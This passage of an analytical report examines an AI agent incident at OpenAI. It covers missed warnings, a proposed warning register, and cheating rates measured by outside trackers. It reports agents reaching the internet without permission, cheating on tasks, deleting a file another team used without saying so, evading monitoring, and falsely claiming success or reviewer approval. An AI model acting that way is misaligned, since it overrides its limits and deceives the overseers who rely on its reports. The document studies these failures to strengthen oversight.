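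Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual researchers and choose which staff they talk to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) A bigger gap for the July incident is that none of the published descriptions covers how OpenAI's staff pass on and act on warnings. A lawsuit that California's attorney general filed against the company in November may reveal more about this, because lawyers in such a case can demand internal messages and question employees under oath. The suit alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

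Anthropic's choice of Accenture raises a different problem, because the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025 and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter advises against this kind of tie. Accenture may still do careful work, but its approval of a remedy would be weaker evidence than METR's.

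### The missed warnings of May to July

An internal OpenAI team had early warnings in late May, when it saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* interprets this as OpenAI cutting off the access, but OpenAI wrote only that the team observed "instances of disallowed internet access". Following up a finding about the organisation would require knowing what the team did next and whom it told, which OpenAI has not explained.

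The on-call staff who let a run continue after the alert of 27 June also knew about the board. So staff had noticed it at least twice before the server failed a week later, but the leaders handling that failure did not know the board existed or why it mattered.

On 5 and 6 July, staff partly fixed the problem by withdrawing a shared password, blocking the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, and restricting what agents could ask the server to do. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed at 12:56 UTC on 6 July, so anyone checking that afternoon would have thought the fix was working. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, 35 hours after the failed attempts.

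Someone who knew that agents had been finding ways out since May might have asked whether they could find another, and might have kept the tests off until a team of testers had looked for one.

The rules OpenAI has promised on escalating warnings and approving restarts are sensible, but as described they have no deadline and nobody outside to check them. A recommendation that outsiders could check might read:

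By 31 March 2027, OpenAI's head of security should set up a single register of all signs that agents are communicating or reaching the internet without permission. Any team that sees such a sign should enter it within 24 hours. Nobody should restart a suspended test until a named manager has read the open entries for the systems involved and recorded why a restart is safe. An outside evaluator should test these rules twice a year and publish the results.

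The evaluator could begin with the old case, by giving the May and June warnings to staff who don't know how the story ends. Would they enter them, and would the manager still restart the tests on 7 July? The evaluator could then plant realistic warnings with different teams and count how many reach the manager in time. If all *n* of them arrive, the evaluator can be 95% confident that OpenAI loses fewer than a share *x* of warnings once

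(1 − *x*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

The evaluator needs 29 successes in a row to show that fewer than 10% of warnings get lost. Staff would have to believe the test warnings were real, because people are more careful when they recognise a drill. Finally, the evaluator could pick real restarts at random and compare each with the register.

A register would help with a failure like May's, when a warning stayed with the team that saw it. It would have done less in June, when the people who knew about the board misjudged it. OpenAI's new rule for pausing runs deals with that kind of mistake. If a follow-up confirmed only one of these changes, the kind of failure the other addresses could happen again.

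### Have agents stopped cheating?

On 1 December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests, one of which measures reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

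Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so it can hide a problem concentrated in a few of them. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%.

Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to 0% because agents have many chances to cheat each day. If an agent cheats with probability *p* at each chance, independently, the probability that it cheats at least once in *n* chances is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

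| Model | Cheating rate | Would match always cheating in | Chance of cheating at least once in 20 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | A fifth of one scenario's runs | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | About one scenario | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Two scenarios | 81% |

These rates are low compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so it is harder for developers to train models to pass them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. But Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of the safety committee that OpenAI says oversees its remedies. This connection doesn't make the scores wrong, but it is a good reason to want a second test before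 relying on OpenAI's lead.

In October the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a second test, CheatBench, which measures how often models take forbidden shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 11%, and that the next model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time. Any OpenAI model on that index must therefore have scored 39% or worse. GPT-6.2 Astra came out later, so it may really be much better. But Opus 5.5 scored 11% on CheatBench and 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, so the rate depends a great deal on what the testers ask models to do and what they count as cheating.

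The obvious "before" figure for OpenAI has the same problem. In July AISI published cheating rates from its hacking tests, with 475 runs for each model. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing 12.6% with 0.8% doesn't show that cheating has fallen since the attack, because AISI set hacking challenges, while Gray Swan mostly sets ordinary work.

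AISI could settle much of this by running its July test on GPT-6.2 Astra. In 475 runs, a model that cheats 12.6% of the time would cheat in about 60, and one that cheats 0.8% of the time would cheat in about four. The differences between the three earlier OpenAI models are small enough to be chance, so a sudden drop from their rates would stand out. Asking the models whether they had cheated would not be a substitute, because AISI found that they did not reliably admit it and described cheating as wrong less than half the time.

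Evidence from ordinary use would be better still. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research group Transluce. Agents seriously evaded monitoring in about 2% of sessions and seriously misrepresented their success in about another 2%. Some merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it. Repeating the study on the newest models would show whether behaviour has improved outside tests, though researchers would need to account for changes in what people ask agents to do.

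### Whether the investigations deserve credit

Even if GPT-6.2 Astra does cheat far less than its predecessors, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack might have had little to do with it. OpenAI says that many of its newer alignment methods "were in development well before the incident". The models also differ in size, training data and much else. Customers dislike agents that fake their work, so developers had a commercial reason to reduce cheating anyway.

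Google's results show how much can change without an outside inquiry. Its rate on the same test fell from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, and no outside team appears to have published an investigation of Google's incident like METR's at OpenAI. But Flash may be a weaker model, so the drop is a poor measure of Google's progress. The same problem would affect a comparison of old and new OpenAI models, and it affects the newer Claude models' better results in replays.

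Developers can show that a remedy works by training two copies of a model, one with the remedy and one without, and running the same tests on both. Anthropic's experiment with training Mythos 5 to accept failure came close to this. Showing that the investigation led to the remedy takes different evidence, such as dated plans. Investigators probably deserve some of the credit if a training change first appears in a company's plans the week after they identified the problem, but not if it was already in the plans before then.

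Low cheating rates also can't show that the organisation has improved, because a company could train a very honest model and still have nobody reading the alerts.

### How lessons reach other developers

News of an incident can be enough to make other organisations act quickly. OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records within two days. But news doesn't always lead to changes. AISI's agents still had open access to the internet during the misbehaviour in its tests between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI had gone public. AISI later admitted that it had not reconsidered that access quickly enough as models became more capable.

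Part of the difficulty may be that the first reports described agents breaking out of a sandbox, so a tester that had deliberately left the internet open could easily think they did not apply. The more general lesson was that an agent given a very hard task may attack outsiders to complete it. This applied directly to AISI, because in a number of its runs faulty instructions had led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the rules.

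Manufacturers can distribute fixes and warnings more reliably. When OpenAI reported the flaws in its package server to JFrog, JFrog could patch the product for every customer, including those who had never heard of the attack. The seaplane's manufacturer sent a safety notice to all operators of that model. But no manufacturer can send out a fix for a habit such as restarting tests too early.

The NTSB deals with this by addressing each recommendation to whoever is best placed to act, which can include a regulator, a manufacturer or a trade association that had no part in the accident. AI investigators could do the same without waiting for a law, though GovAI wants lawmakers to require developers to fix failures and share what they learn. METR or AISI could send each general recommendation to every leading developer, ask for a dated reply within 90 days, and publish the replies side by side.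 A developer could reply that it already follows the recommendation, that it plans to by a certain date, or that it disagrees and why. Customers and regulators could also see which developers hadn't replied.
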